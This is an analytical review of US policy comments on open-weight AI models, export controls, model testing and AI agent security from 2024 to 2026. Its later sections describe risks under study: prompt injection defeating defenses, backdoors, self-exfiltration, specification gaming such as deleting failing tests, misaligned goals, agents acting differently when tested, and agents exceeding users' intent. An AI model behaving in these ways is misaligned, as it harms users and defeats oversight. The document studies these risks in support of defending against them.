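Those who worried about open models stressed above all that a release can't be undone. MIRI called it "an irreversible action" and gave three reasons why a low risk on the day of release was not enough. Nobody can monitor people who run the model on their own computers. Those people can remove its safety training at little cost. And somebody may later discover a technique that gives the model dangerous abilities its testers never saw, even if they tested it well.

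MIRI knew of two possible technical remedies, both still at the research stage: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that resist retraining for specified harmful tasks.

OpenAI had reached a similar view through its own products. It published GPT-2 in stages during 2019 and watched for misuse before releasing the full weights. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through its servers, partly because it could not adjust access to an open model if it turned out to be harmful. For later models, it advised testers to try retraining a model for malicious purposes before anyone published the weights. It still expected frontier abilities to "eventually proliferate widely" and wanted governments to prepare, for example by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

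OpenAI also made money by selling access to closed models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told NTIA to be wary of warnings from AI companies that wanted to protect themselves from competition, according to the Open Source Initiative's summary of the filing. The point about motives is fair, but it doesn't disprove the case of the state-backed hackers, and MIRI wasn't selling a model. OpenAI returned to open releases in August 2025, when it published the weights of two language models called gpt-oss.

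Meta conceded that the developer of an open model "can't issue patches". It argued that many outsiders examine an open model and report what they find, whereas a criminal who finds a flaw in a closed model keeps quiet. Developers had sent Meta dozens of bug reports and suggestions about Llama 2, which led to changes in the next generation. Those changes are a real benefit, but they don't fix the flaws in copies of Llama 2 that people kept.

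In practice, Meta accepted that some models should stay private. It had restricted access to AudioBox, a sound generator that could imitate voices, and withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, went a little further, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Both camps cited leaks. MIRI took the 2023 leak of the weights of Meta's first Llama model as a sign that powerful models would spread unless developers guarded them better. Meta argued that closed models "create an illusion of security", since a thief or a careless employee can still release them. The two conclusions are compatible, because security measures that sometimes fail can still be worth having.

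Supporters of openness also drew on the history of software. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) noted that 96% of the code bases in one industry review contained open-source code, and argued that decades of experience contradicted the idea that openness is riskier. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) compared limits on open models to past attempts to restrict encryption, and expected them to be just as ineffective. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2024) thought the analogy with software held only in part, because people can misuse a capable model in ways that don't apply to most software, and because nobody can find a mistake by reading billions of numerical weights the way a programmer can by reading open code.

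Commenters also estimated how long open models would lag behind closed ones, since the lag gives defenders time to prepare. MIRI based its estimate on one pair of models. GPT-3.5 appeared in March 2022 and Mixtral, an open model of similar ability, in December 2023, so MIRI reasoned that open models matching the closed systems of early 2024 might arrive by early 2026. The Center for AI Policy put the lag at about a year and a half in a comment that NTIA quotes. Withers expected rising costs and secrecy to lengthen the lag. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a year ahead of MIRI's date.

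These disputes reflected a disagreement about the burden of proof. MIRI wanted developers to publish weights only if "one can be confident that this will not cause significant harm". The Stanford letter called for "substantial empirical evidence" of danger before the government placed substantive requirements on developers. MIRI and OpenAI both thought the science of assessing AI risks was at an early stage, which made the choice of default more important. With poor tests, a developer can seldom prove that a powerful model is safe, so MIRI's rule would keep most powerful models closed. A regulator can seldom prove that such a model is dangerous, so the Stanford group's rule would leave most of them open. In a passage that TechFreedom (2024) quotes, NTIA found the evidence insufficient to settle the matter either way.

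### Theft and rival states

By 2025 China was a much larger part of the argument. Anthropic told OSTP to expect AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The United States was trying to slow China's progress by restricting sales of advanced chips. But a trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them gets the model without buying the chips used to train it. Anthropic warned that the theft of "even a single frontier model" could seriously damage the whole export control system.

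Anthropic's filing makes a stronger case for how damaging theft would be than for how likely it is. Anthropic cited no case in which a state had stolen a frontier model, and argued instead from how much the models are worth. It kept to its wider argument after the White House published its plan, still calling for strict export controls in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*.

Other commenters cited the same rival to argue for fewer rules. When NTIA asked what the most severe risk was, Meta named American restrictions on open models while other countries were investing in them. It cited 5G, the mobile phone standard, as a precedent. Unclear American rules about dealing with the Chinese company Huawei had discouraged US firms from joining the committees that set standards, and Meta thought this had helped Huawei dominate the market. The R Street Institute, a pro-market think tank, also warned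 NTIA that burdensome regulation could weaken national security.

Both sides used DeepSeek's R1 to support their arguments in 2025. Anthropic cited it as evidence that the government must be able to test foreign models quickly. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), a summary of the firm's filing, cited it as evidence that other countries catch up if America neglects competitiveness.

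Meta's position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, because preventing theft of a model does little good if anyone can download it for free. Meta argued that without open American models, the world's developers would build on models that reflect other countries' values. This may be right about trade and influence, but it doesn't address the danger of the model itself in a rival's hands. But good open Chinese models weaken the case for restricting American ones, since an attacker could use a Chinese model instead.

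### Speculative fears and the demand for evidence

Ramaswamy and his colleagues objected to "onerous regulatory requirements based on speculative fear". Their own proposal was to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone, and they gave three reasons:

- American law has usually worked this way. No statute says how to build a computer, but it is illegal to use one to hurt somebody.
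- Laws on fraud, consumer protection and civil rights already apply to people who use AI, and legislators can fill any gaps.
- Rules on development weigh most on small companies, some of which have no lawyer on staff.

These arguments are about law and costs. The summary doesn't assess what advanced models could do, so it gives little reason to think the fear is misplaced. a16z also has money at stake. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), the firm described itself as a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers.

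People who ask the government to wait for evidence can mean two different things. The Stanford group argued that the evidence available in 2024 did not justify strict rules and asked the government to pay for more research, so a convincing study of biological risk might have changed its advice. Stanford HAI (2025) again asked for "evidence-based AI policy". But a16z's Action Plan summary objected to regulating development at all, and a study showing that a model could help design a virus would not obviously address that objection.

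In the same docket, Anthropic also made compulsory tests conditional on evidence of danger, but it wanted the government to have the staff and computers to look for that evidence. This is a good reply to those who want evidence first, because waiting is reasonable only if someone is gathering the missing information.

The better reply to a16z's broader objection is in the earlier docket, where MIRI wrote that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks "onto the non-consenting public". Punishment works when the threat of it deters offenders and society can absorb the harm done before they are caught. It works badly against someone who wants to start a pandemic, and it is unclear how it would apply to an AI system that nobody controls.

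a16z has since given some ground. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* has nine main proposals, and the third is to "protect against catastrophic cyber and national security risks". The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* places the roadmap about a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, which he signed in December 2025. The firm still put punishing harmful uses first, and its heading on catastrophe covers misuse and security rather than loss of control.

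### Harm that AI already does

In a joint letter to NTIA, the ACLU (2024), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and two other groups wrote that AI systems were "already affecting individuals' access to crucial life opportunities". They covered nine areas of life. A property manager's chatbot had turned away families who paid rent with housing vouchers, until a housing charity sued and the parties settled. Medicaid programs in Idaho and Arkansas had used algorithms that arbitrarily cut or denied benefits. Exam-monitoring software had flagged disabled students' movements as cheating.

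This argument is the best documented, because the groups could cite lawsuits, audits and press investigations of harm to real people. This evidence applies less to frontier models, since many of the examples involve simple statistical scoring. The groups acknowledged this and wanted NTIA to consider those older systems too.

The groups noted that open models had prompted much discussion of risk, and their letter does not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. They asked NTIA to recognize the benefits of openness as well, mainly because outside auditors can check an open system for discrimination. But they did not want openness to become "a broad exemption from regulation", which separates them from the investors and companies who also praised it. They were closer to MIRI on the burden of proof. They wanted independent auditors to examine a system before anyone used it, and said an organization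 should use it only if the benefits outweighed the harms.

The Stanford letter lends some support to the view that officials had focused on the wrong risks. Its signatories said that some risks had received "disproportionate policy attention with little substantiated evidence", while sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults were already causing harm. MIRI did not dispute that other risks were important, but said they were outside its expertise. It argued from the scale of the potential harm, saying that the benefits of AI "should not come at the cost of safety from catastrophic harms".

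Livelihoods came up mostly in the 2025 docket, where thousands of individuals wrote about copyright and the effects on artists. Anthropic, whose concern about work was more general, expected visible, large-scale economic effects to begin in 2025 and asked federal statisticians to track how people use AI in their jobs.

### Security language for the Action Plan

Some authors described loss of control differently for different readers. The Center for AI Policy did so within one document. It warned OSTP about a "robot rebellion", quoting a former OpenAI researcher, but its main request was for "national security audits". Its earlier *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) framed the issue as keeping the weights of "high-risk" models from spreading.

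In 2024 MIRI listed Anthropic among the developers that track self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of a data center, as a primary risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also signed the statement on extinction that Davis cited. Yet Anthropic never mentions "loss of control" in its ten-page submission to OSTP. The closest it comes is requesting a study of how to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act largely on their own. This request is the last item in a list about protecting AI companies from spies and thieves. Measures that stop thieves from copying a model would probably also make self-exfiltration harder, so Anthropic could ask for protection against both while mentioning only theft.

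Other organizations used similar language in March 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote that powerful systems must "stay under human control" in a sentence that began with America staying at the forefront of AI (ARI, 2025). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-backed nonprofit, referred to "national security and public safety risks". Advocates of openness also changed their arguments. In 2024 the Stanford group had defended open models mainly on grounds of evidence, science and competition. In the 2025 filing, Stanford researchers listed open innovation first, as "a strategic advantage for U.S. competitiveness".

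All of this may be sincere. OSTP had asked about American dominance, a new administration was in office, and a company can worry about both China and its own models. But an official who read only Anthropic's filing would have learned a good deal about chip smuggling and almost nothing about why the company's chief executive had signed a statement on human extinction. Davis, writing in the same docket, described the danger as humans losing control of AI and said it was "not a partisan issue".

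## What submissions ask for on testing and oversight

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, safety lobbyists and civil rights groups all told OSTP in 2025 that AI systems should be tested. They did not all mean the same thing by a test, and their proposals ranged from voluntary standards to compulsory audits. A few commenters wanted a halt to AI development.

### What "evaluation" means

Commenters use the word "evaluation" for several different checks.

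A capability test measures whether a model can help with a dangerous task, such as planning a cyberattack or producing a pathogen, so a high score indicates greater risk. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asks that the government be able to run these tests where it has "unique expertise", for example on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

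A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people. An auditor might check whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The auditor usually needs records of real decisions, so the audit covers the product that an employer or landlord uses, not just the underlying model.

A reliability check tests whether a product does its job. The digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) warned OSTP that agencies could waste tax money on "snake oil" AI tools, according to a comparison of the filings by the legal affairs site Just Security.

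A chatbot could be accurate and fair and still give useful advice to someone making a pathogen. CDT therefore wanted standards to cover privacy harms, discrimination and "lack of fitness for purpose" as well as catastrophic risks, IAPP reported. By contrast, a company that asks for "national security evaluations" is asking only for capability tests.

People who worry about loss of control also need tests that measure what a model tends to do when it has the chance. The think tank CNAS proposed that American and Chinese experts work together on detecting deception, attempted self-replication and "circumventing human control" in AI models.

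### Voluntary standards

The mildest proposal is for NIST to write testing methods that companies may use or ignore. Microsoft and IBM both cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to finding and reducing an AI system's risks. Carvão and colleagues quote the software company ServiceNow and the drug maker Johnson & Johnson asking in identical words for "voluntary—rather than compulsory" standards.

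Google argued that standards often keep up with technology better than definitions or thresholds in law. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but it leaves open whether standards should be mandatory, because a law can require companies to follow a standard that experts update every year.

CDT (2025) also wanted NIST to continue its voluntary standards, but it asked agencies to protect people's rights through regulation as well. Other civil society groups, including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, thought technical governance alone was not enough.

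In its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, recommended "narrowly-tailored formal standards" for how and when developers should measure their models. METR was worried that AI systems would speed up AI research in a destabilizing feedback loop. A company can use a new model for its own research long before selling it, so a test just before release could come too late.

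### A government testing center

In March 2025, the AI Safety Institute at NIST already had testing agreements with companies, but its future was in doubt. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* described it as being "gutted."

Anthropic wanted to keep the institute. It also wanted NIST to develop national-security tests with intelligence agencies and AI companies, and to write a protocol for running them systematically. Testers would have access to classified computers.

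OpenAI (2025) suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single "front door" to the federal government. Companies would work with it on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and could test models on secure federal premises. In return they would get classified information about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress can preempt state law, so the Commerce Department could not grant that protection by itself.

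Google wanted NIST to lead on voluntary evaluations and proposed an international norm of "home government" testing. A developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of assessments, and other countries would accept the results without retesting the model. This would save companies a lot of duplicated work. But a country that agreed would be relying on tests that Google wanted to be voluntary and limited mainly to national security, and a European regulator could not use them to judge whether a model discriminates.

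Hardly any of these commenters opposed a testing center as such. The Center for Data Innovation expected states to write conflicting rules if no federal body set standards, so it wanted to keep the institute but refocus it. IFP (2025) asked for a "fast and effective" capacity to evaluate models for national security. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, called for continued public investment in the science of AI safety and security.

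a16z proposed a different institution. Its National AI Competitiveness Institute would give startups and researchers computing power, data and evaluation tools, as Ramaswamy and colleagues explain. It would help small companies test their own models, but would not check those models on the government's behalf.

### Disclosure and incident reports

Rules could also require developers to disclose what they know about their models. Many developers already publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Google supported these as an industry norm but opposed compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting around a model's safeguards.

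The roadmap objection is a good reason to keep the details of safeguards private, but a weaker reason to withhold whether a company ran a test or roughly what it found. IBM accepted more disclosure requirements than Google did. It thought they should cover when a company is using AI and how the developer trained it, although it wanted bias testing to stay voluntary.

CNAS, the Center for Data Innovation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a national database of AI incidents. Organizations would report failures, and analysts would look for weaknesses that several systems share, much as security teams use NIST's database of software flaws. The value of such a database depends on how many companies report to it, and a company has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing failure. CSET also recommended protecting whistleblowers at frontier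 AI companies, which could reveal some incidents that their employers conceal.

Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels through which AI companies and intelligence agencies could share information about threats. In July 2025, after the White House published its plan, Anthropic also called "AI development transparency standards" a crucial next step.

Businesses objected mainly to cost. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked the government to avoid "unnecessary information collection" in any reporting rule.

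### Independent audits

In an audit, someone other than the developer does the testing. The Center for AI Policy requested "national security audits," and GovTech, a news site about government technology, lists a call for third parties to carry out such audits.

The Leadership Conference wanted legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments, in which an organization works out whom a system could harm before using it. It was concerned about systems that affect loans, jobs, housing and arrests. The Center for AI Policy wanted rules for the few large models that could threaten national security, and considered most smaller systems relatively benign. Many of the systems that concerned the Leadership Conference are small, and a law that covered only the largest models would exempt most of them.

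EFF, a digital rights group, objected to "secret and untested algorithms" in government decisions about people's jobs or asylum claims. It wanted agencies to take public comments before buying such tools. CDT asked for an independent body inside the executive branch, with access to classified information, to oversee AI in national security work, where the public can't see what agencies are doing.

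IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to compulsory outside audits. The venture capital firm True Ventures called state requirements for impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". Compliance costs would matter most for bias rules, which could apply to thousands of small companies. Cost is a weaker objection to audits of frontier models, because few startups can afford to train one.

### Mandatory tests

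Among the big developers, Anthropic came closest to asking for compulsory tests, on the condition that evidence first showed critical national security risks. Carvão and colleagues summarize this as support for "mandatory model evaluations", although they also quote the condition. Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough or specify that the tests must come before release.

OpenAI wanted the whole arrangement to be optional. Google, writing about foreign rules, argued that governments should "generally not impose regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. a16z opposed any regulation of model development, which by implication includes compulsory tests.

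Another objection is that existing law is enough. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a think tank, argued in a later OSTP docket on regulatory reform, opened in September 2025, that technology-neutral laws already address most AI-related harms. It pointed to agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. The argument is fairly strong for biased hiring tools, since discrimination law applies to an employer whatever software it uses. It is much weaker for capability tests, because no general federal statute at the time required a developer to check whether a model could help design a pathogen.

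### Licensing and a halt

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's permission to train or release a model above some threshold. The regulator could refuse permission after a failed test, or withdraw it if the developer broke the conditions. OpenAI and Microsoft supported a version of this in 2023. IBM opposed licensing later that year, arguing that it would damage open innovation and let established companies capture the regulator. The concern about capture is reasonable, since established companies can afford a lengthy application and have more influence over the rules. But OpenAI's and Microsoft's interest in the outcome doesn't show that their safety argument was wrong.

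Commenters in the 2025 docket who called for a halt gave little detail about how it would work. To enforce one, a government would have to define which training runs to stop and find a way to detect secret ones. OpenAI's filing described the American lead over China as "not wide" and narrowing, which is an argument against a halt by the United States alone. That argument is much weaker against the international halt that MIRI's leaders proposed, if each country could verify that the others had stopped.

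### Eight positions in the 2025 docket

The table compares eight filings. The entries for Meta, Microsoft and the Leadership Conference come from accounts by Carvão and colleagues and by Platformer, and the a16z entries come mostly from the firm's own summary. A dash means that neither the filing nor these accounts give a clear position.

| Commenter | Mandatory testing | Government testing center | Liability | Preemption | Export controls |
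|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, voluntary cooperation | Perhaps "reimagine" the AI Safety Institute | Protection for companies that cooperate | Yes, of state rules on frontier model security | Keep three tiers of countries, but put more in the top tier |
| Anthropic | Yes, if evidence shows critical security risks | Preserve the institute and expand testing | — | — | Tighten chip rules, restrict some model weights |
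| Google | No, voluntary evaluations | NIST should lead; no mention of the institute by name | Developers not responsible for users' misuse | Yes, of state laws affecting frontier models | Lighter burden on US cloud companies, better enforcement |
| Meta | — | — | — | Yes | None on open models |
| Microsoft | Prefers voluntary frameworks | Fund NIST properly | — | — | Broadly supportive |
| a16z | No rules on model development | New institute to equip startups and researchers | Punish people who use AI to break the law | Federal lead on models; states police harmful conduct | — |
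| Center for AI Policy | National security audits of advanced AI | — | — | — | $75 million more a year for enforcement |
| Leadership Conference | Enforceable bias audits | — | — | — | — |

The wording that Carvão and colleagues attribute to companies may not always be accurate. They quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", but Anthropic wrote on the page they cite that theft could "significantly harm" it.

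Liability and preemption matter for testing because several commenters proposed legal protection for developers that cooperate with the government or follow set practices. OpenAI offered the government cooperation in exchange for protection from state rules. The Abundance Institute (2025) suggested a safe harbor law that would exempt developers who followed a set of "light-touch practices" from other state and federal requirements. Those practices could include tests. Such a law would give companies a strong incentive to run the listed tests, but it might also stop a state from requiring more if those tests turned out to be poor.

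Google argued that whoever controls a step should be responsible for it, and that developers often can't see how customers use their models. This is persuasive when a bank misuses a general-purpose model to screen loans, but less so when a model can help with biological weapons, because the developer is best placed to discover that ability before anyone uses it.

Supporters of preemption cited the number of state bills. OpenAI counted 781 proposals in the first months of 2025, but IAPP points out that some bills in such counts would not affect the private sector, and most state bills never become law. EFF welcomed the states' activity as a sign that legislators were starting to address fairness.

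On export controls, the submissions mainly discussed the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips. OpenAI wanted to remove the limits on how much computing power top-tier countries could buy. Anthropic worried more about smuggling through the middle tier, where a buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without review. It also wanted to stop sales to China of the H20 chip, which the existing rules did not cover. Meta worried mainly that export rules might cover open models.

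### The same companies in 2023

Some of the same companies had asked for much stricter oversight in NTIA's accountability docket, which closed in June 2023, less than two years before the Action Plan docket.

OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Its position had partly shifted by August 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, and argued that such rules should be federal. By March 2025 it was asking for voluntary cooperation and federal preemption of state laws. It named SB 1047 as the kind of law to preempt, but its section on regulation asked for no binding federal rules on frontier models to replace it.

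Anthropic told NTIA that the government should require outside experts to attack a model before release to find dangerous behavior, and that developers should report large training runs in advance. It also said developers should halt deployment and notify regulators if a model exceeded a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's 2025 filing is milder because it makes mandatory testing depend on evidence the government has yet to gather. But the filing also cites the company's October 2024 essay supporting targeted regulation, so Anthropic had not given up on binding rules.

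Microsoft proposed licenses for highly capable models in a May 2023 policy paper. Two years later, its filing emphasized NIST and public trust, and Carvão and colleagues place the company among supporters of voluntary frameworks.

Google changed least between the two dockets. In 2023 it opposed a new "Department of AI" and wanted NIST to advise each industry's existing regulators. It told OSTP much the same in 2025. Its position shifted later. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, a Google paper that cites a version of the company's safety framework from after September 2025, suggests a "frontier AI regulatory organization". One model for it is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates stockbrokers under government supervision. For less capable AI, Google still saw no need for new regulatory regimes that duplicate existing rules.

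Companies probably softened their submissions between 2023 and 2025 partly because they were addressing different officials. Google wrote that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and that this was starting to change under the new administration. The 2025 filings are therefore better evidence of what companies thought officials would accept than of what the companies privately considered safe.

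### What happens after a failed test

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all supported testing for risks such as a new model helping a person with little training to make a dangerous virus. But their proposals would lead to different results if a developer found such a risk shortly before release.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the government would learn of a risk found in a company's test only if the company had joined the voluntary program. The government could then offer classified intelligence and tools to reduce the risk. OpenAI also wanted "strong protections for any company information shared", so the public might never hear about the test. The company would decide whether to release the model.

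Google's plan also leaves the decision with the developer, though NIST would write guidelines on when a model needs stronger safeguards. A foreign government that accepted "home government" testing would not run its own test before the model entered its market.

Anthropic's measures would make federal testers more likely to discover the problem, and once there was enough evidence, the developer would have a legal duty to look for it. But the 2025 filing does not say that a developer must withhold a model that fails, a requirement Anthropic had recommended to NTIA in 2023. An official who adopted all of the filing's testing proposals would still have no power to stop the release.

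The Center for AI Policy's audits would need rules on who chooses the auditor and on access to classified knowledge. An auditor chosen by the developer might face pressure to approve the model, and one from outside government might lack the classified knowledge needed to judge it. Publishing the audits would be harder still, because a full report on how the model helped would be useful to an attacker. A regulator could publish the result and keep the method secret.

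Secrecy of that kind would be much harder to defend for a bias audit. If a tenant-screening tool fails its audit, rejected applicants need to know so they can challenge the decision, and publishing the result doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The Association for Computing Machinery's policy committee asked for records that would let users and oversight bodies "trace how outcomes are reached", and CSET wanted standard ways to contest AI decisions. A single law on "AI evaluations" would have to treat the virus test and the tenant-screening audit differently, and most of the filings that ask for evaluations deal with only one of them.

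## The 2026 docket on the security of AI agents

CAISI's January 2026 request about AI agents was much narrower than OSTP's 2025 request, which invited almost any idea about AI policy. It concerned computer security, and its notice supplied most of the vocabulary. NIST listed agents that pursue the wrong goals among the risks, but none of its questions mentioned them. Most answers focused on attacks by outsiders, with some important exceptions.

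### Three risks and five groups of questions

NIST wanted to hear about the new risks that come from building a machine learning model into an agent. It described three:

1. Outsiders attack the model. They might corrupt its training data, or hide hostile instructions in material that the agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection.
2. Someone deliberately builds in a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off.
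3. Nobody has tampered with the model, but its behavior still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. It might expose secrets, corrupt data or stop something from working.

NIST gave two examples of the third risk. One was specification gaming, which means following the literal wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests that fail. The other was misaligned objectives, which are goals the developers did not intend. People who worry about loss of control care most about misaligned objectives, because a model could pursue the same wrong goal across many different tasks.

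The questions came in five groups:

| Group | What NIST wanted to know | Priority questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threats | What threatens agents but not ordinary software, and how are the threats changing? | 1(a), 1(d) |
| 2. Security practices | Which controls work, and which existing cybersecurity guidelines apply? | 2(a), 2(e) |
| 3. Assessment | How can developers find weaknesses, and how can anyone judge a particular agent? | 3(a), 3(b) |
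| 4. Deployment environments | How can people limit what an agent reaches, undo its actions and monitor it? | 4(a), 4(b), 4(d) |
| 5. Additional considerations | Where would government help, research or foreign experience be useful? | None |

Question 2(a) mentioned prompt injection as something a model should withstand. No question mentioned specification gaming or misaligned objectives, although several were broad enough to cover them. Question 1(a) asked about any threat unique to agents, and 4(b) asked about undoing "unwanted actions" without specifying a cause. NIST particularly invited comments from agent developers, companies that deploy agents, and computer security researchers, many of whom think about attackers as part of their work.

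### The Technology Policy Institute's review

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the docket in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a paper for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. They counted more than 80 substantive comments and listed about 70. The docket numbers on their list run as high as 535, so NIST probably received several hundred comments.

Many commenters seem to have followed NIST's priorities closely. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Docusign answered exactly the nine priority questions, and that OpenAI answered those nine plus three more. But their records of the answers are incomplete, and omit five of the eleven questions that Anthropic answered.

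Commenters most often asked NIST to extend its existing guidance. Amazon, Microsoft, CSET and several trade associations wanted NIST to add material on agents to documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework and SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls. Cybersecurity Dive quotes TechNet, a technology trade group, asking for "alignment with existing risk management frameworks". Extending existing guidance would spare companies from learning a second system, but any gaps in the old documents would carry over to the new ones.

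Commenters broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection was the leading threat. Some cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past a model's defenses more than 90% of the time. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others therefore wanted at least one deterministic control outside the model, meaning a fixed rule that the model can't override. For example, ordinary software could block every payment above a set amount.

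Another large group wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, with limited permissions that an administrator can quickly revoke. Okta, which sells identity software, wanted "first-class digital identities" for agents, and GoDaddy proposed a naming service tied to internet domains. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST chooses could give its owner a lasting advantage.

Anthropic (2026) raised a different concern, that if agents identify themselves to websites, the companies that carry web traffic could block them or charge them a toll. Developers would then have a reason to disguise their agents, and those who didn't would be worse off. This is a real problem for a voluntary standard, though Anthropic also sells agents that browse the web and would have to pay any such toll.

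Commenters most often recommended least privilege, isolation and monitoring. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. Isolation keeps the agent in a restricted computing environment, so that a mistake or an attack does less damage. Several companies also wanted a person to approve the most consequential actions. Docusign gave the example of an agent renewing a $1 million contract without such approval.

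Trade associations wanted all such guidance to be voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt it would stay voluntary in practice, because courts may treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may require compliance. They found only one commenter, a trade group for app developers, that directly raised the effect on small firms.

None of their ten takeaways is about misaligned objectives. This omission matters less for some controls than for others. Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do whether an attacker has hijacked it or it has gone wrong by itself. An identity check is much less useful in the second case, since the agent's credentials are valid. Testing that consists only of attacks may also miss what an agent does when nobody is attacking it.

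### Filings on uncompromised agents

Some commenters do seem to have discussed the third risk. In a parenthesis in the tenth takeaway, Wallsten and Oh Lam note that Anthropic and Microsoft found the government's definition of a security incident unsuitable for cases where an authorized agent causes harm.

Anthropic opened its filing by describing an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and still does something harmful. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete the past month's emails and those from a particular person. The user means only that person's emails from the past month, but the agent deletes everything in both groups. In another, an agent with no access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets and other files it may read. Anthropic wrote that "existing frameworks have no category for a failure where nothing malfunctioned".

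It supported this claim by going through NIST's own publications:

- SP 800-61, on responding to incidents, defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority". All seven of its examples begin with "an attacker".
- AI 100-2, on attacks against machine learning, leaves out failures that come from flawed design.
- AI 800-1 covers deliberate misuse and excludes accidental harm to public safety.
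- AI 600-1, on generative AI, named misalignment as a risk in its April 2024 draft, but the final version three months later did not.
- SP 800-218A covers how developers build AI systems, and excludes how anyone runs them.

Anthropic thought each of these limits was reasonable by itself, but together they left out harm caused by the agent. This is a strong argument for new definitions, because an analyst who searches for stolen passwords won't find an agent that does harm with its own passwords.

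The examples are fairly mild, though. They involve misunderstandings and unwelcome workarounds, and none shows an agent working against the people in charge of it. Anthropic mentioned its research on sabotage by models only briefly, when it discussed whether monitors catch consequential actions and reported "meaningful but incomplete coverage".

Anthropic's requests were also modest. It asked NIST for shared terms, better measurements and more data from companies, and it opposed "prescriptive technical mandates" because designs were changing quickly. It also shared some data on how users oversee its programming agent. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic inferred that experienced users still supervise agents, but do it by stepping in partway through a task. The data can't show whether they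 step in at the right moments.

Still, Anthropic's emphasis had changed since its Action Plan filing, which listed control over models that act on their own last, after items about espionage and theft. A year later, Anthropic put harm by an uncompromised agent first. Agents had become more common in the meantime, but NIST had also included the risk in its notice, so Anthropic could raise it without appearing to change the subject.

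Five researchers addressed the same risk in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). They thought the main problem was unreliability, and wrote that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat". They predicted, apparently correctly, that most other commenters would concentrate on attacks and backdoors.

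Their evidence came from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave each agent the same task five times and also varied the wording, the data format and the working conditions. They then measured four things:

- Consistency: does the agent do the same thing each time?
- Robustness: does it cope with small changes?
- Predictability: can it tell when it is likely to fail?
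- Safety: does it break rules, and how bad are the results?

The researchers found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Larger models were sometimes less consistent because they had more ways to approach a task. The researchers thought agents running critical infrastructure alone would need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, and that none came close. Newer models may do better, but the researchers are still right that one successful run is weak evidence of what an agent will do next time.

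However, measuring reliability is only a partial substitute for testing for misaligned objectives. An agent that pursued the wrong goal every time would get an excellent score for consistency. The safety measure could detect the problem if the agent broke a rule during the test, but not if the agent behaved well only because it recognized the test.

Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, compared a misaligned agent to an untrustworthy employee whose every action is authorized. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, he argued that the understanding an agent needs to work in a complex organization would also help it understand how the organization supervises it. Tests should therefore check whether an agent behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

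Mallah also described a slower way to lose control. If an organization hands important work to agents, its staff may gradually forget how to do the work or spot mistakes. Managers would still have the authority to shut the agents down, but the organization could no longer do without them. This could happen even if the agents had no goals of their own, and it resembles the Center for AI Policy's warning about dependence on unreliable AI.

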